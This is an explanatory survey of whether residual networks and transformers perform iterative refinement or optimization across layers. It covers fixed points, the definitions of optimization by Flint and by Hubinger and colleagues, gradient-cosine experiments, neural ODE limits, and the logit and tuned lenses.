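# Iterative refinement across the layers of residual networks and transformers

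## Residual networks, fixed points and two definitions of optimization

A residual network is a neural network in which each layer computes a correction and adds it to a running state instead of replacing that state. The design dates from 2015, when it made very deep image classifiers practical to train. Transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models, have the same additive structure. A forward pass is one run of such a network from input to output, with the trained weights held fixed.

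The additive form suggests that the state is a rough estimate of the answer, that each layer improves it a little, and that the output is the estimate after the last layer. Researchers call this iterative refinement. If this reading is right, a forward pass resembles a numerical solver, such as the routine a calculator uses to find a square root, and one can ask whether it converges as a solver does and whether it amounts to optimization. The resemblance may also be superficial, because a stack of different layers can end near the right answer without converging to anything.

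### The residual update

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced residual networks because adding layers to an ordinary deep network raised its error on the training images as well as on new ones, which overfitting alone would not explain. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a plain 34-layer network got 28.54% of the validation images wrong, against 27.94% for an 18-layer one. A deeper network could always match a shallower one by copying its layers and having the extra layers pass their input through unchanged, but training failed to find that solution. He and colleagues therefore had the layers learn only the difference F(x) = H(x) − x, where H(x) is the desired mapping, and used a shortcut connection to add x back in. The layers can then pass x through unchanged by outputting zero. With shortcuts, the 34-layer network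 had an error of 25.03%, against 27.88% for the 18-layer one, and the deepest of their ImageNet networks had 152 layers.

In that original version a further nonlinear function followed each addition. *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016) moved it inside the block, which left pure addition between one block and the next. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, write the result as

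h(i+1) = h(i) + F_i(h(i)),

where h(i) is the state that enters block i, a long list of numbers, and F_i is whatever that block computes from it. The final state is therefore the starting state plus the sum of all the corrections. The corrections are not independent of one another, since each block works from a state that already contains the earlier ones.

Any function H whose input and output have the same size can be written as x + (H(x) − x), so the residual form does not by itself restrict what a block does. He and colleagues likewise argue that both forms should be able to approximate the same functions, but differ in how easily training finds them. A block may add a small adjustment to the old state, or it may add something that cancels that state and replaces it, and we can only tell which by measuring. He and colleagues found that the learned corrections were generally small, but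 this is only a first hint in favour of refinement.

A transformer applies the same update to text. It turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, the embedding, and then alternates attention layers, which move information between tokens, with MLP layers, which process each token's vector separately. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear projection and writes to it by addition. A last step, the unembedding, converts the stream into a score for every possible next token. Whatever one layer adds stays in the stream until another removes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components remove information by reading it and writing out its negative. Such an addition clears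 information from the stream and shouldn't be counted as a better guess.

Some newer models widen the residual stream with hyper-connections, which maintain several parallel streams and use learned matrices to mix them and route them into and out of each layer (*Ablate and Rescue*, 2026). *mHC* (2025) attributes instability in large training runs to this mixing, which can amplify or weaken the signal without bound. According to *GHC* (2026), several recent large language models use a simplified version that leaves the streams unmixed between layers, so each stream again receives plain additions. *Ablate and Rescue* points out that most methods for interpreting transformers assume a single stream and do not carry over directly to models with several.

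### Different layers, or one block repeated

The subscript in F_i matters because it allows each block to compute a different function. A feedforward network here means one of fixed depth whose layers each have their own weights, so twelve blocks apply twelve different functions in sequence. Weight tying removes the subscript, so every step uses the same F and depth becomes the number of repetitions. Liao and Poggio (2016), in *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex*, observed that a very deep residual network with tied weights is exactly a shallow recurrent network, which applies one function repeatedly. Their direct implementation had orders of magnitude fewer parameters than the corresponding residual network and performed about as well on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Looped transformers apply the same idea to language by passing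 the state through the same stack of layers several times. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) writes one pass through the loop as a single map, h(t+1) = Φ(h(t)).

Only a weight-tied network can be run for any number of steps, because it applies the same function at each one. A network of twelve different functions stops after the twelfth. Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022) state in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* that talk of limiting behaviour at large depth is meaningless without weight tying. Repeating the twelfth block would add a thirteenth step, but the result would be a different network that was never trained with that step.

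If a weight-tied network settles into the same state from every starting state, and the input only sets the starting state, then the input cannot affect the result. The usual remedy is input injection, which feeds the original input x into every step, so that z(t+1) = f(x, z(t)), where z is the running state. Each input then defines its own update, with its own fixed point.

### What repetition can lead to

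Anil and colleagues illustrate long-run behavior with two systems that each update a single number, x. The first adds 1 to x at every step. The second replaces x with (x + 1)/2, which is the same as adding (1 − x)/2, or half the remaining distance from x to 1. Both are therefore residual updates.

Starting from 9, the counter goes to 10, 11, 12 and so on without end, and its value depends on where it started and how long it ran. The halving system goes from 9 to 5, 3, 2, 1.5, 1.25, and from −7 to −3, −1, 0, 0.5, 0.75. After t steps, the distance to 1 is the original distance divided by 2 to the power t. It never reaches zero, but ten steps from 9 bring it below 0.01. If someone changes the state from 1.25 to 101 mid-run, the halving system continues with 51, 26, 13.5 and still approaches 1. In the counter, a change like this shifts every later value by the same amount.

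A fixed point is a state that the update leaves unchanged. The halving system has a fixed point at 1, while the counter has none because no number equals itself plus one. The fixed-point error is the size of the change that one more update would make, which in a tied residual network is the size of the correction F(h). A small error does not guarantee that a fixed point is near. For example, the update x + 0.001 has an error of only 0.001 everywhere but has no fixed point.

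Not every fixed point attracts nearby states. The map that takes x to 2x − 1 also has a fixed point at 1, but a start at 1.01 leads to 1.02, 1.04, 1.08 and so on, further from 1 each time. The teaching handout *Definitions about attracting and repelling* (2001) gives the standard definitions for one-variable maps. A fixed point attracts a starting value if repeated updates from there tend to it, its basin of attraction is the set of all values that it attracts, and it is an attractor if the basin includes every value sufficiently close to it. For the halving system, the basin is the whole number line. The lecture notes *Attraction and Repulsion* (2001) use the map that takes x to x²(3 − 2x), which has attractors at 0 and 1 with a boundary between their basins at 1/2, so a start at 0.4 tends to 0 and a start at 0.6 tends to 1. Such a system returns to its attractor after a small disturbance,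 but a larger one can send it to the other attractor. The word "attractor" only describes where typical trajectories go, although the same notes report that some evolutionary biologists objected to it because it seemed to imply a purpose.

A contraction is an update that multiplies the distance between any two states by at most some fixed factor below 1. The halving system is a contraction with factor 1/2, because the difference between (x + 1)/2 and (y + 1)/2 is half the difference between x and y. The counter is not a contraction, because it leaves all distances unchanged. Under mild conditions, a contraction has exactly one fixed point, and repeating the update from any starting state converges to it.

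A trajectory can also settle into a limit cycle, a repeating sequence of states that nearby trajectories approach. For example, if we apply the halving rule to the size of x and flip the sign at every step, the state goes from 9 to −5, 3, −2, 1.5, −1.25, and approaches a steady alternation between −1 and 1. Whether we see a cycle can depend on when we read the state. If a loop consists of four different layers, reading the state after every layer may show four states in rotation, while reading it once per loop shows a single fixed point. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that many looped models settle into constant cyclic trajectories, and *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) collects reports of orbits and slow drifts as well.

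Anil and colleagues call a network path independent if it reaches the same long-run behaviour on a given input from any starting state. That behaviour can be a limit cycle. They contrast gradient descent on a bowl-shaped function, where extra steps get closer to the bottom from any starting point, with a weather simulation, where running past Tuesday does not improve Tuesday's forecast.

### Two definitions of optimization

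Alex Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from any starting point in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and that still tends towards the same targets if disturbed on the way. The physical system includes both the part that does the work and the part that changes. One of Flint's examples is a computer that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent on (x² − 2)², repeatedly moving its guess in the direction that decreases this function. If someone overwrites the guess while the program runs, the next steps start to correct it. A billiard table is not an optimizing system, because nudging a moving ball changes where the balls come to rest. A bottle cap that keeps water in a bottle doesn't qualify either, because its basin is no larger than its target set. A molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to go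 back in. Flint treats robustness as a matter of degree, and adds a separate measure, retargetability, for whether a very small change to the system would make it converge just as reliably on a different target.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, instead define an optimizer by the algorithm it runs, not by its input-output behaviour. A system qualifies if it internally searches through possible outputs, policies, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function that is "explicitly represented within the system". The bottle cap fails again, this time because the search for a shape that would hold water was run by a human designer and not by the cap. TreeQN qualifies because it is a reinforcement-learning agent that searches a tree of predicted future states to value its actions. The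 training algorithm of any neural network also qualifies, since it searches over weights, but whether the trained network runs its own search during a forward pass is a separate question.

In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Evan Hubinger called optimization "notoriously difficult to define" and mentioned Flint's post among the attempts. The dispute is still open, but the two definitions agree about ordinary image classifiers. Flint lists a feedforward network that identifies faces as an AI system but not an optimizing system, and Hubinger and colleagues say that training optimizes image classifiers but the classifiers, in general, perform no optimization themselves. If refinement turned out to be optimization in a strong sense, it would contradict a judgement that both sides share.

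### Four questions for every case

Claims about refinement tend to run together several properties that come apart even in one-line systems.

1. Does each step improve the estimate? This needs a yardstick, usually the loss, a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. Jastrzębski and colleagues accordingly formalize refinement as movement down the loss surface. Improvement at every step does not imply convergence. If the right answer is 10, the counter that starts at 0 improves its estimate ten times running and then walks straight past.

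2. Is there one update whose repetition has a limit? A stack of different layers has no such update. With a looped network one can run far more steps than training used and watch the fixed-point error, along with the state itself, in case small changes add up to a slow drift.

3. Does the state return after a disturbance, or from other starts? The idle update, in which x stays x, has a limit from every start and corrects nothing. To find out, one has to overwrite the state in mid-run or begin somewhere else. Anil and colleagues, for instance, restart a network on one input from the final state that it reached on another.

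4. Do the updates depend on an objective, so that changing the objective changes the result? Half a step of gradient descent on (x − a)²/2 takes x to (x + a)/2, which for a = 1 is the halving system again. If a is a stored quantity that the update consults, then replacing 1 by 5 moves the resting place to 5. If the 1 is simply part of the arithmetic, an observer can still describe the system as minimizing its distance to 1, but that description is available for anything that settles at a point. Hubinger and colleagues call an objective inferred in this way, from behaviour alone, a behavioral objective, and remark that bricks and bottle caps arguably have one. An answer therefore takes an intervention on the candidate objective, with the rest of the network left alone. A change of input is not enough, because the output of any useful network changes with its input.

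## Image classifiers whose blocks move down the loss gradient

The idea of refinement began partly as an attempt to explain why residual networks and the brain differ so much in depth. The deepest residual networks of 2015 had 1,202 layers, while the main visual pathway of a primate brain has about half a dozen areas. Liao and Poggio conjectured that the deep networks worked well because they acted like a shallow circuit run many times. Their proof that the two are equivalent covers only networks whose blocks share weights, so it was still unknown whether the blocks of an ordinary residual network, which have separate weights, do anything like repeating a step.

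### Refinement or an ensemble

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, proposed that the guess applies to ordinary networks. An image classifier of this kind consists of stages, and the state keeps its shape within each stage. Between stages, the network shrinks the image grid and adds channels, which are separate maps of features. Greff and colleagues proposed that the first block of a stage makes a rough estimate of some features and that the later blocks refine that estimate. New levels of abstraction would then appear only between stages.

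Let a(k) be the value of a feature after block k, and A the value it is approaching. The proposal requires the error, a(k) − A, to average to zero over many images at every block of the stage, which means the corrections must also average to zero. Greff and colleagues checked this on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with a 50-layer network. The average error stayed close to zero in the first three stages but not in the fourth, where the early estimates were too low. In every stage, the spread of the errors shrank from block to block.

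The shrinking spread is weaker evidence of refinement than it seems, because A is the stage's own final output, and a random walk also gets closer to its end point as fewer steps remain. Distinguishing refinement from a random walk requires a measure that comes from outside the stage.

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, explained the same networks without appealing to iterative refinement. The signal can go through or around each block, so a network with n blocks contains 2ⁿ routes from input to output. They compared these routes to an ensemble, a group of models that average their predictions and perform almost as well when one is removed.

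Veit and colleagues' main evidence came from damaging a 110-layer residual network with 54 blocks after training it on CIFAR-10. Deleting a single block made no noticeable difference, except for the few blocks that shrink the grid. In VGG, an older design without shortcuts, deleting any one layer reduced accuracy to chance. With ten blocks deleted, the residual network kept 2⁴⁴ of its 2⁵⁴ routes and still classified about 80% of the images correctly. Swapping blocks also raised the error only gradually. They then estimated how much of the training signal travels along routes of each length. Almost all of it came from routes through 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all routes.

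"Ensemble" is a loose description here, as Veit and colleagues acknowledge. Members of an ensemble compute their outputs separately, but each residual block applies a nonlinear function to the sum of everything before it, so the network's output can't be split into one contribution per route. Littwin and Wolf (2016) found in *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* that the mix of routes also changes during training, with routes shorter than half the network's depth dominating early and longer ones gaining weight later. *On residual network depth* (2025) reviews several later attempts to make the ensemble view more mathematically rigorous.

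The damage experiments don't show which of the two views is right. If each block improves an already usable estimate, then the next block receives a slightly worse estimate of familiar features when one is deleted, and blocks that work on the same features should be partly interchangeable. Greff and colleagues interpreted the same results this way. Measuring the direction in which each block moves the state would help distinguish the two views.

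### The Taylor-expansion argument

Jastrzębski and colleagues supplied both the measurement and a reason to expect a particular answer. Let ℓ(h) be the loss when the network's final classifier reads the state h, and let g(i) be the gradient of ℓ at h(i), the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Block i adds F_i to the state. A first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curve by its tangent, gives the loss after the block:

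ℓ(h(i+1)) ≈ ℓ(h(i)) + F_i · g(i).

The dot product F_i · g(i) is negative when the correction points more against the gradient than along it. The next block starts from h(i+1), so the same expansion applies there with a new gradient. If we write out the expansions for all blocks from i to the last one, N−1, and add them up, the intermediate losses cancel:

ℓ(h(N)) ≈ ℓ(h(i)) + F_i · g(i) + F_{i+1} · g(i+1) + … + F_{N−1} · g(N−1).

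Training lowers the left-hand side. It can do this by lowering ℓ(h(i)), which gives the later blocks a better starting point, or by making the dot products negative. This is the basis for the claim that training encourages residual blocks to move the state down the loss surface.

The approximation drops terms that grow with the square of the correction, so a negative dot product with the gradient guarantees a lower loss only if the step is small enough. In the halving system from the previous section, the loss is (x − 1)²/2, so at x = 9 the loss is 32 and the gradient is 8. The formula predicts that the halving step of −4 will change the loss by −32, but the loss falls by only 24, to 8. A step of −20 also has a negative dot product with the gradient, but it moves x to −11 and raises the loss to 72.

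We can also infer less about individual blocks from the sum than it may seem, because any path made of small steps from a high loss to a low one must have a negative total, whatever produced the path. One block may raise the loss if others make up for it, and a network could in principle keep its answer in a form that the classifier cannot read until a single large step near the end. It therefore takes experiments to show that the descent is spread over many blocks in small steps.

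The argument applies directly only in the last stage. The final classifier accepts only states of the right shape as input, so ℓ(h(i)) has no direct meaning in earlier stages. In ResNet-110, the 110-layer network that Jastrzębski and colleagues studied most closely, the last stage contains 18 of the 54 blocks.

### What the blocks do

They trained four kinds of residual network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 image classes. For each block, they computed the cosine between its correction and the loss gradient, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. A cosine of −1 means the correction points straight down the gradient, and 0 means it is at right angles to the gradient. The average cosine was negative for every block, and in the deeper networks it was more negative for later blocks.

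The size of the corrections varied much more. In two of the networks, which had no trained layers between their blocks, the first block's correction was up to twice as long as the state it was added to, and deleting that block ruined the predictions. The first-order argument barely applies to a step this large, so Jastrzębski and colleagues describe the early blocks as learning a new representation and only the later ones as refining it. Later corrections were small, and deleting one had little effect. ResNet-110 and a wider, shallower network showed a milder version of the same pattern, presumably because the trained layers between their stages make some of the changes to the representation.

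With a classifier attached after each block of the last stage, accuracy rose gradually from block to block. The loss of language models also falls gradually across layers.

To see which images account for the gains, the researchers looked at borderline examples, where a change of less than 10 percentage points in probability would flip the prediction to or from the correct class. Over the last five blocks of ResNet-110, the next block corrected a significant share of these, but the loss rose on images that the network already classified correctly. Over the whole training set, the loss fell at each of the five blocks, while on the test set it rose after the last.

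### How much a cosine of −0.1 means

For the last block of ResNet-110, the cosine between the block's correction and the loss gradient was about −0.1, an angle of 95.7 degrees. The part of the correction that lies along the gradient has a tenth of the correction's length and so 1% of its squared length. To first order, the block lowers the loss a tenth as much as a step of the same length straight down the gradient would. The other 99% cannot be there to help later blocks, since this is the last one.

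Still, a cosine of −0.1 is more than six standard deviations from what random directions would give on average. The state in the last stage is an 8 × 8 grid with 64 channels, or 4,096 numbers. The cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016.

That comparison somewhat overstates how unusual the result is, because it assumes that all 4,096 numbers vary independently. The classifier averages each channel over the grid, which tends to make the gradient similar at different positions. If the gradient and the correction were both uniform across the grid, only 64 free directions would remain, the standard deviation would be 1/8, and −0.1 would be unremarkable for a single image. However, the reported figure is an average over many images, and random directions would average out to zero, so the tendency is real but weak.

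### A gradient that needs the answer

The blocks of a classifier cannot run gradient descent on the loss at test time, because the gradient depends on the correct label and the network receives only the image. Changing a test image's label from "cat" to "dog" changes the gradient but not the output of any block, so these updates do not depend on the test image's loss. Training has fixed functions whose outputs tend to point in directions that reduce the loss on images like those in the training set.

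Jastrzębski and colleagues draw a close parallel with gradient boosting. In boosting, each new model learns to predict the negative gradient of the loss left by the earlier models, and the final predictor adds up all of their outputs. The labels guide the fitting, but the fitted predictor is a fixed sum, and few people would say that it optimizes anything when it is applied to a new case. The comparison also makes refinement and ensembles seem less opposed, since a boosted predictor is an ensemble whose later members correct the earlier ones.

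A block can strengthen the guess already contained in the state without knowing the label. Raising the probability of the favoured class from 90% to 95% lowers the loss from 0.105 to 0.051 if that class is right, and raises it from 2.30 to 3.00 if it is wrong. If the network has learned the training set almost perfectly, strengthening its guesses lowers the loss on nearly every training image. Most test images would still show a negative cosine, but the few misclassified ones, with their large losses, could raise the total loss. Jastrzębski and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits their finding that the last block lowers the training loss and raises the test loss.

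### Repeating a block and sharing weights

They also ran the last block of the trained ResNet-110 for 20 extra steps. Simply repeating the block made the state explode, as one would expect if each step lengthens the state a little, since growth of 10% per step makes it 6.7 times as long after 20 steps. They therefore multiplied the block's output by a scaling factor. The average cosine then stayed negative throughout, and the training loss fell from 0.0012 to 0.001, but the test loss rose. Accuracy on the borderline test images went from 43% to 53%, but there were only about 51 of them, so the gain was roughly five of the 10,000 test images.

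This shows that the direction learned by the last block remains useful for a while past the point where training stopped, but it doesn't show that the state converges. The experimenters had to set the step size themselves to keep the state in a region where the block behaves well. They tracked loss and accuracy, but didn't test whether the state came to rest or would return after being disturbed.

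If the later blocks all do similar work, they should be able to share weights. Jastrzębski and colleagues tried this in ResNet-110 by using one set of weights from the fifth block onwards in each stage. The activations exploded before training began, because the network applied the same operation repeatedly. After training, the shared network fitted the training images less well than the ordinary ResNet-110 and did worse on new images than a 38-layer network with a similar number of parameters.

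The remedy was to give each step its own batch normalization, which rescales activations to a standard mean and spread, with a small initial scale. The shared network then had a test error of 6.62% on CIFAR-10, against 6.99% for the 38-layer network and 6.13% for the ordinary ResNet-110, which has three times as many parameters. On CIFAR-100 the advantage over the 38-layer network disappeared. Liao and Poggio had also found that sharing normalization statistics across steps hurt performance and that separate statistics restored it.

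Separate normalization for each step makes the steps slightly different functions. It also requires fixing the number of steps in advance, because a step that never occurred in training has no normalization statistics. The shared networks that worked best therefore do not repeat exactly the same update. Other weight-tied networks do converge when they are trained for it.

### Depth as continuous time

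If the corrections are small enough, one can treat depth as time. Suppose a network has N blocks and block n adds f(h, θ_n)/N to the state, where θ_n stands for the block's weights. This is Euler's method, the simplest way of solving a differential equation in small steps, applied to

dh/ds = f(h, θ(s)), with s running from 0 to 1.

Such an equation defines a model called a neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE. In this limit, the terms omitted from the Taylor expansion vanish, so the integral of the dot products equals the change in loss exactly. The integral still determines only the total, so the dot product at any particular depth can have either sign.

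*Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* (Sander, Ablin and Peyré, 2022) shows that adding depth does not by itself ensure that a trained network approaches such a differential equation. In a network of N blocks that each add θ²/N, with θ alternating between 1 and −1, every block adds 1/N, for a total of 1. A continuous curve through the same weights must pass through 0 between 1 and −1, and if θ changes at a steady rate between blocks, the equation gives a total of only 1/3. The gap stays at 2/3 however many blocks there are. It closes if neighbouring blocks have similar weights, and the paper proves that training preserves this similarity for linear blocks that start out similar and with a small loss.

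Because a differential equation can be run backwards, they also tried reconstructing earlier states from later ones during training instead of storing them. This failed for a standard 101-layer network on ImageNet. It worked for a much deeper network that began with tied weights and then untied them, which reached 75.1% accuracy, compared with 77.8% for the standard network with ordinary training. This success is not evidence that the network approximates a differential equation, because their error bound for the reconstruction requires small, well-behaved corrections but does not require neighbouring blocks to be similar.

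Direct inspection of weights has mostly produced evidence against the neural ODE. Cohen, Cont and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Properties of Deep Residual Networks*, trained fully connected networks of up to 10,321 layers. With tanh, a smooth activation function, the weights varied smoothly with depth after rescaling, but they scaled in a way that leads to a different, linear equation. With ReLU, which has a kink at zero, the weights contained a noise-like part, and removing it made the training loss about ten times larger. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, which were the closest of the tested networks to those used in practice, Cohen and colleagues found neither a smooth limit nor a noisy one.

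Marion, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit regularization of deep residual networks towards neural ODEs*, extended the positive result to nonlinear blocks, provided that the network starts training as an approximation to an ODE. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the networks whose trained weights looked smooth were less accurate. With a smooth activation function and identical initial weights in all blocks, the trained weights looked smooth and test accuracy was 79.9%. With the usual independent random initial weights, the trained weights were not smooth and accuracy rose to 85.7%. ReLU networks reached about 88%, and their trained weights were not smooth with either initialization.

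The state can follow a smooth path even when the weights are irregular. In *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, Chizat (2025) considers networks with independent random starting weights and corrections that shrink in proportion to 1/depth. Over many layers the randomness averages out, and the state follows what Chizat calls a mean ODE. For depth L and M units per block, the error after a fixed number of training steps is of order 1/L + 1/√(LM), so a deep network can be close to the limit even if each block is narrow. In *Infinite ResNets are Gaussian Mean ODEs*, Chaintron, Chizat and Maass (2026) prove a version in which the size of the state also grows, and show that training is then equivalent to gradient descent on the limiting equation.

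These theorems cover a bounded number of training steps, and the one by Chaintron and colleagues assumes a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU. The gradient descent in their theorem is the ordinary training of the weights, so the result does not imply that the state descends a loss as it passes through the layers.

A forward pass could fit an ODE perfectly and still not converge. The equation runs from s = 0 to s = 1, its rule can change throughout, and the state need not slow down before the end. A state that moves straight down the gradient of a fixed loss surface follows such an equation, but so does a counter that adds the same amount at every step, with dx/ds = 1.

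## Language-model predictions read off at each layer

The final classifier of a residual image network works only on states from the last stage, but a transformer's residual stream keeps the same size throughout, so researchers can apply the unembedding to the state after any layer. This lets them follow a prediction through the whole network and check whether its loss falls along the way. In *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference*, Brothers, Tien and colleagues (2024) use the name "iterative inference hypothesis" for the claim that each block updates the prediction in a direction that lowers the loss.

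### The logit lens

In a transformer with N layers, the predicted probabilities for the next token are

p = softmax(U · norm(h(N))),

where norm rescales the final state to a standard size, U is the unembedding matrix, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The logit lens, a technique from 2020, puts an earlier state h(i) in place of h(N), which leaves out the corrections from all later layers:

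LogitLens(h(i)) = softmax(U · norm(h(i))).

To use it, one runs the network once, saves the state after every layer, and applies the same final operations to each saved state. The procedure needs no training, and at the last layer it gives the network's actual output.

Brothers and colleagues read off the predictions of GPT-2 XL at each of its 48 layers, using prompts whose correct completion was the last word of an English idiom. For "pie in the", the most probable token was "same" after each of the first nine layers and "midst" for the next eleven. "Pudding" and "midst" then alternated up to layer 24, followed by "mouth" for four layers and "pie" for nine. "Sky" was the most probable token from layer 38 onward, with a final probability of 99.5%. The early candidates fit the words "in the" but, unlike the later ones, have nothing to do with pies.

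They measured progress on 330 idioms by computing the cross-entropy after each layer, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the lens assigns to the true last word. The median fell almost monotonically through the network, both for idioms GPT-2 XL completed correctly and for those it got wrong, but it ended much higher for the wrong ones. In the correct cases, layers 20 to 38 contributed most to the fall.

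Brothers and colleagues also computed the cross-entropy of the final output against the network's own top token. It averaged 0.43 for correct completions and 1.91 for wrong ones, which correspond to probabilities of about 65% and 15%. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.92, meaning that a random correct completion had a lower cross-entropy than a random wrong one 92% of the time. They connect this result to how quickly and how fully the state converges. However, the measure is the network's confidence in its answer, and it depends only on the final output. The result shows that GPT-2 XL is less confident when it is wrong, which would be true whatever path the state had taken.

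### The tuned lens

The logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 but poorly on several other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that for BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often just the current input token in more than half the layers. They also found that the lens was biased by comparing each token's average probability over many texts with its average in the final output. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two sets of averages differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. By the same measure, the outputs of two Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differed by only 0.0068 bits. With a bias this large, a token can seem to become more likely through the layers merely because the lens underestimates its probability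 early on.

Belrose and colleagues identified two causes. The corrections from later layers do not average to zero, so leaving them out removes a constant that the unembedding relies on. The layers may also represent the same feature differently, so the unembedding, which fits the last layer, misreads earlier ones. The tuned lens therefore adds a trained vector b_i and a trained matrix A_i for each layer:

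TunedLens(h(i)) = LogitLens(A_i h(i) + b_i).

Training adjusts A_i and b_i to minimize the KL divergence between the network's final output and the lens's output, while the network stays frozen. Because the target is the network's own output and not the true next token, extracting information that the network ignores does not reduce the lens's loss.

The tuned lens had a much smaller bias and a lower perplexity than the logit lens. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens. Perplexity fell monotonically with depth, and Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, found the same pattern in Mamba and RWKV. These language models carry a fixed-size memory along the text instead of looking back at every earlier token, but they have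 residual blocks, as transformers do.

A prediction can approach the final output while moving away from the correct answer. Belrose and colleagues gave three models classification tasks with wrongly labeled examples in the prompt. The accuracy of the predictions read off with the tuned lens peaked at 40% to 45% in an early layer and dropped to chance by the last layer. The later layers may still have been good at predicting text, since a prompt full of wrong labels makes another wrong label likely.

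### Frequent tokens first

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, used the tuned lens to study which tokens the early layers predict. They ran GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on Wikipedia passages cut off at random points, and grouped each layer's top token by its frequency in English Wikipedia. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the top predictions after the first layer, compared with about a third at the last layer. Roughly 80% of those early predictions had changed by the last layer. When the first layer's top token was outside the 1,000 most common, it changed almost every time. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine".

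They also recorded the layer at which the eventual output first became the top token. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, this happened around layer 5 for determiners such as "the", but close to layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. This does not necessarily mean that determiners need less computation. If the lens shows "the" after the early layers of almost every passage, it will match the output early whenever the output is "the".

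Comparing facts partly avoids this problem. When Pythia-6.9B correctly recalled a fact with a three-token answer, the first token became the top prediction around layer 27 on average, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Later tokens are easier to predict because the earlier ones are already in the text, as with "City" after "New York".

On multiple-choice questions, the permitted answers, such as the letters A to D, rose to the top ranks in the first half of the network, and their order kept changing in the second half. Gupta and colleagues tested this division without a lens. While the network processed a multiple-choice question, they overwrote its state at one layer with the state from a sentiment question, whose answers are "positive" and "negative". The network still answered with a letter if the overwritten layer was early, but answered "positive" or "negative"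 if it was late.

This is the kind of disturbance test that Flint's definition requires. The network recovers from an early overwrite but not from a late one, presumably because after an early overwrite the remaining attention layers can still retrieve the question from the other tokens. The experiment only measured whether the answer was one of the permitted letters, so it doesn't show that the network returned to the correct one.

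### Is the prediction in the network or in the lens?

A lens trained to match the final output will tend to show predictions that approach that output. If a state contains no information about the next token, a tuned lens can do no better than ignore the state and return the average of all the final outputs, in which common tokens rank highest. It would then show "the" as an early prediction even though the network had made no prediction. As later states contain more usable information, the lens's output gets closer to the final one.

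The gradual approach is still an empirical finding, because a network could keep its answer in a form that no matrix A_i can translate until the last layer. The perplexity would then stay high and drop all at once. Brothers and colleagues also found a gradual fall with the logit lens, which is untrained, and measured it against the true word rather than the network's output. Part of that fall may come from the logit lens misreading early states, so the fall isn't an exact measure of how much the prediction improves.

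Belrose and colleagues also ran a test that needs no trained lens, repeating the gradient measurement from the image classifiers on Pythia-6.9B. At every layer, the cosine between the correction and the loss gradient was negative at least 95% of the time. Its absolute value never exceeded 0.05, so at most 0.25% of a correction's squared length lay along the gradient. This suggests that the corrections tend weakly but consistently towards lower loss.

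The evidence that early layers favour common tokens depends more on which lens is used. With the logit lens, Gupta and colleagues found the opposite, that the top tokens at early layers come mostly from outside the 1,000 most common. They attribute this to the logit lens being unable to decode early layers. They also checked that the tuned lens gives each token about the same average probability as the final output does. However, a lens that ignored the hidden state and always returned the average output would pass this check perfectly, so passing it doesn't show that early layers favour common tokens.

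In a stronger control, they retrained the lens with the contribution of "the" to the training loss cut by a factor of 1,000. If the lens merely returned what its training rewarded, it should then have almost stopped predicting "the", but "the" remained the second most common top token in the early layers of Pythia-6.9B. This makes a pure artefact less likely but doesn't rule it out, because they changed the weight of only one token, and a lens that learns to favour other common words could favour "the" along with them.

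A lens may decode a prediction that the network does not use. To test this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions in the state that most affected the tuned lens's output. They then erased each direction from the network's state by replacing its value with the average, and let the remaining layers run. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, a direction's effect on the lens's output and its effect on the network's final output had a rank correlation of 0.89. They found no direction that had a large effect on the lens's output but little effect on the network's. In a second test, on Pythia-160M, they replaced the values along the ten most important directions with values from another text. The lens's output and the network's output tended to change in similar ways, especially in later layers.

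These interventions show that the lens relies on features that the network also uses, but not that the next layer takes the decoded prediction as its input and improves it. A feature indicating that the passage is about food could affect both the lens and the later layers even if the network had made no prediction at that point.

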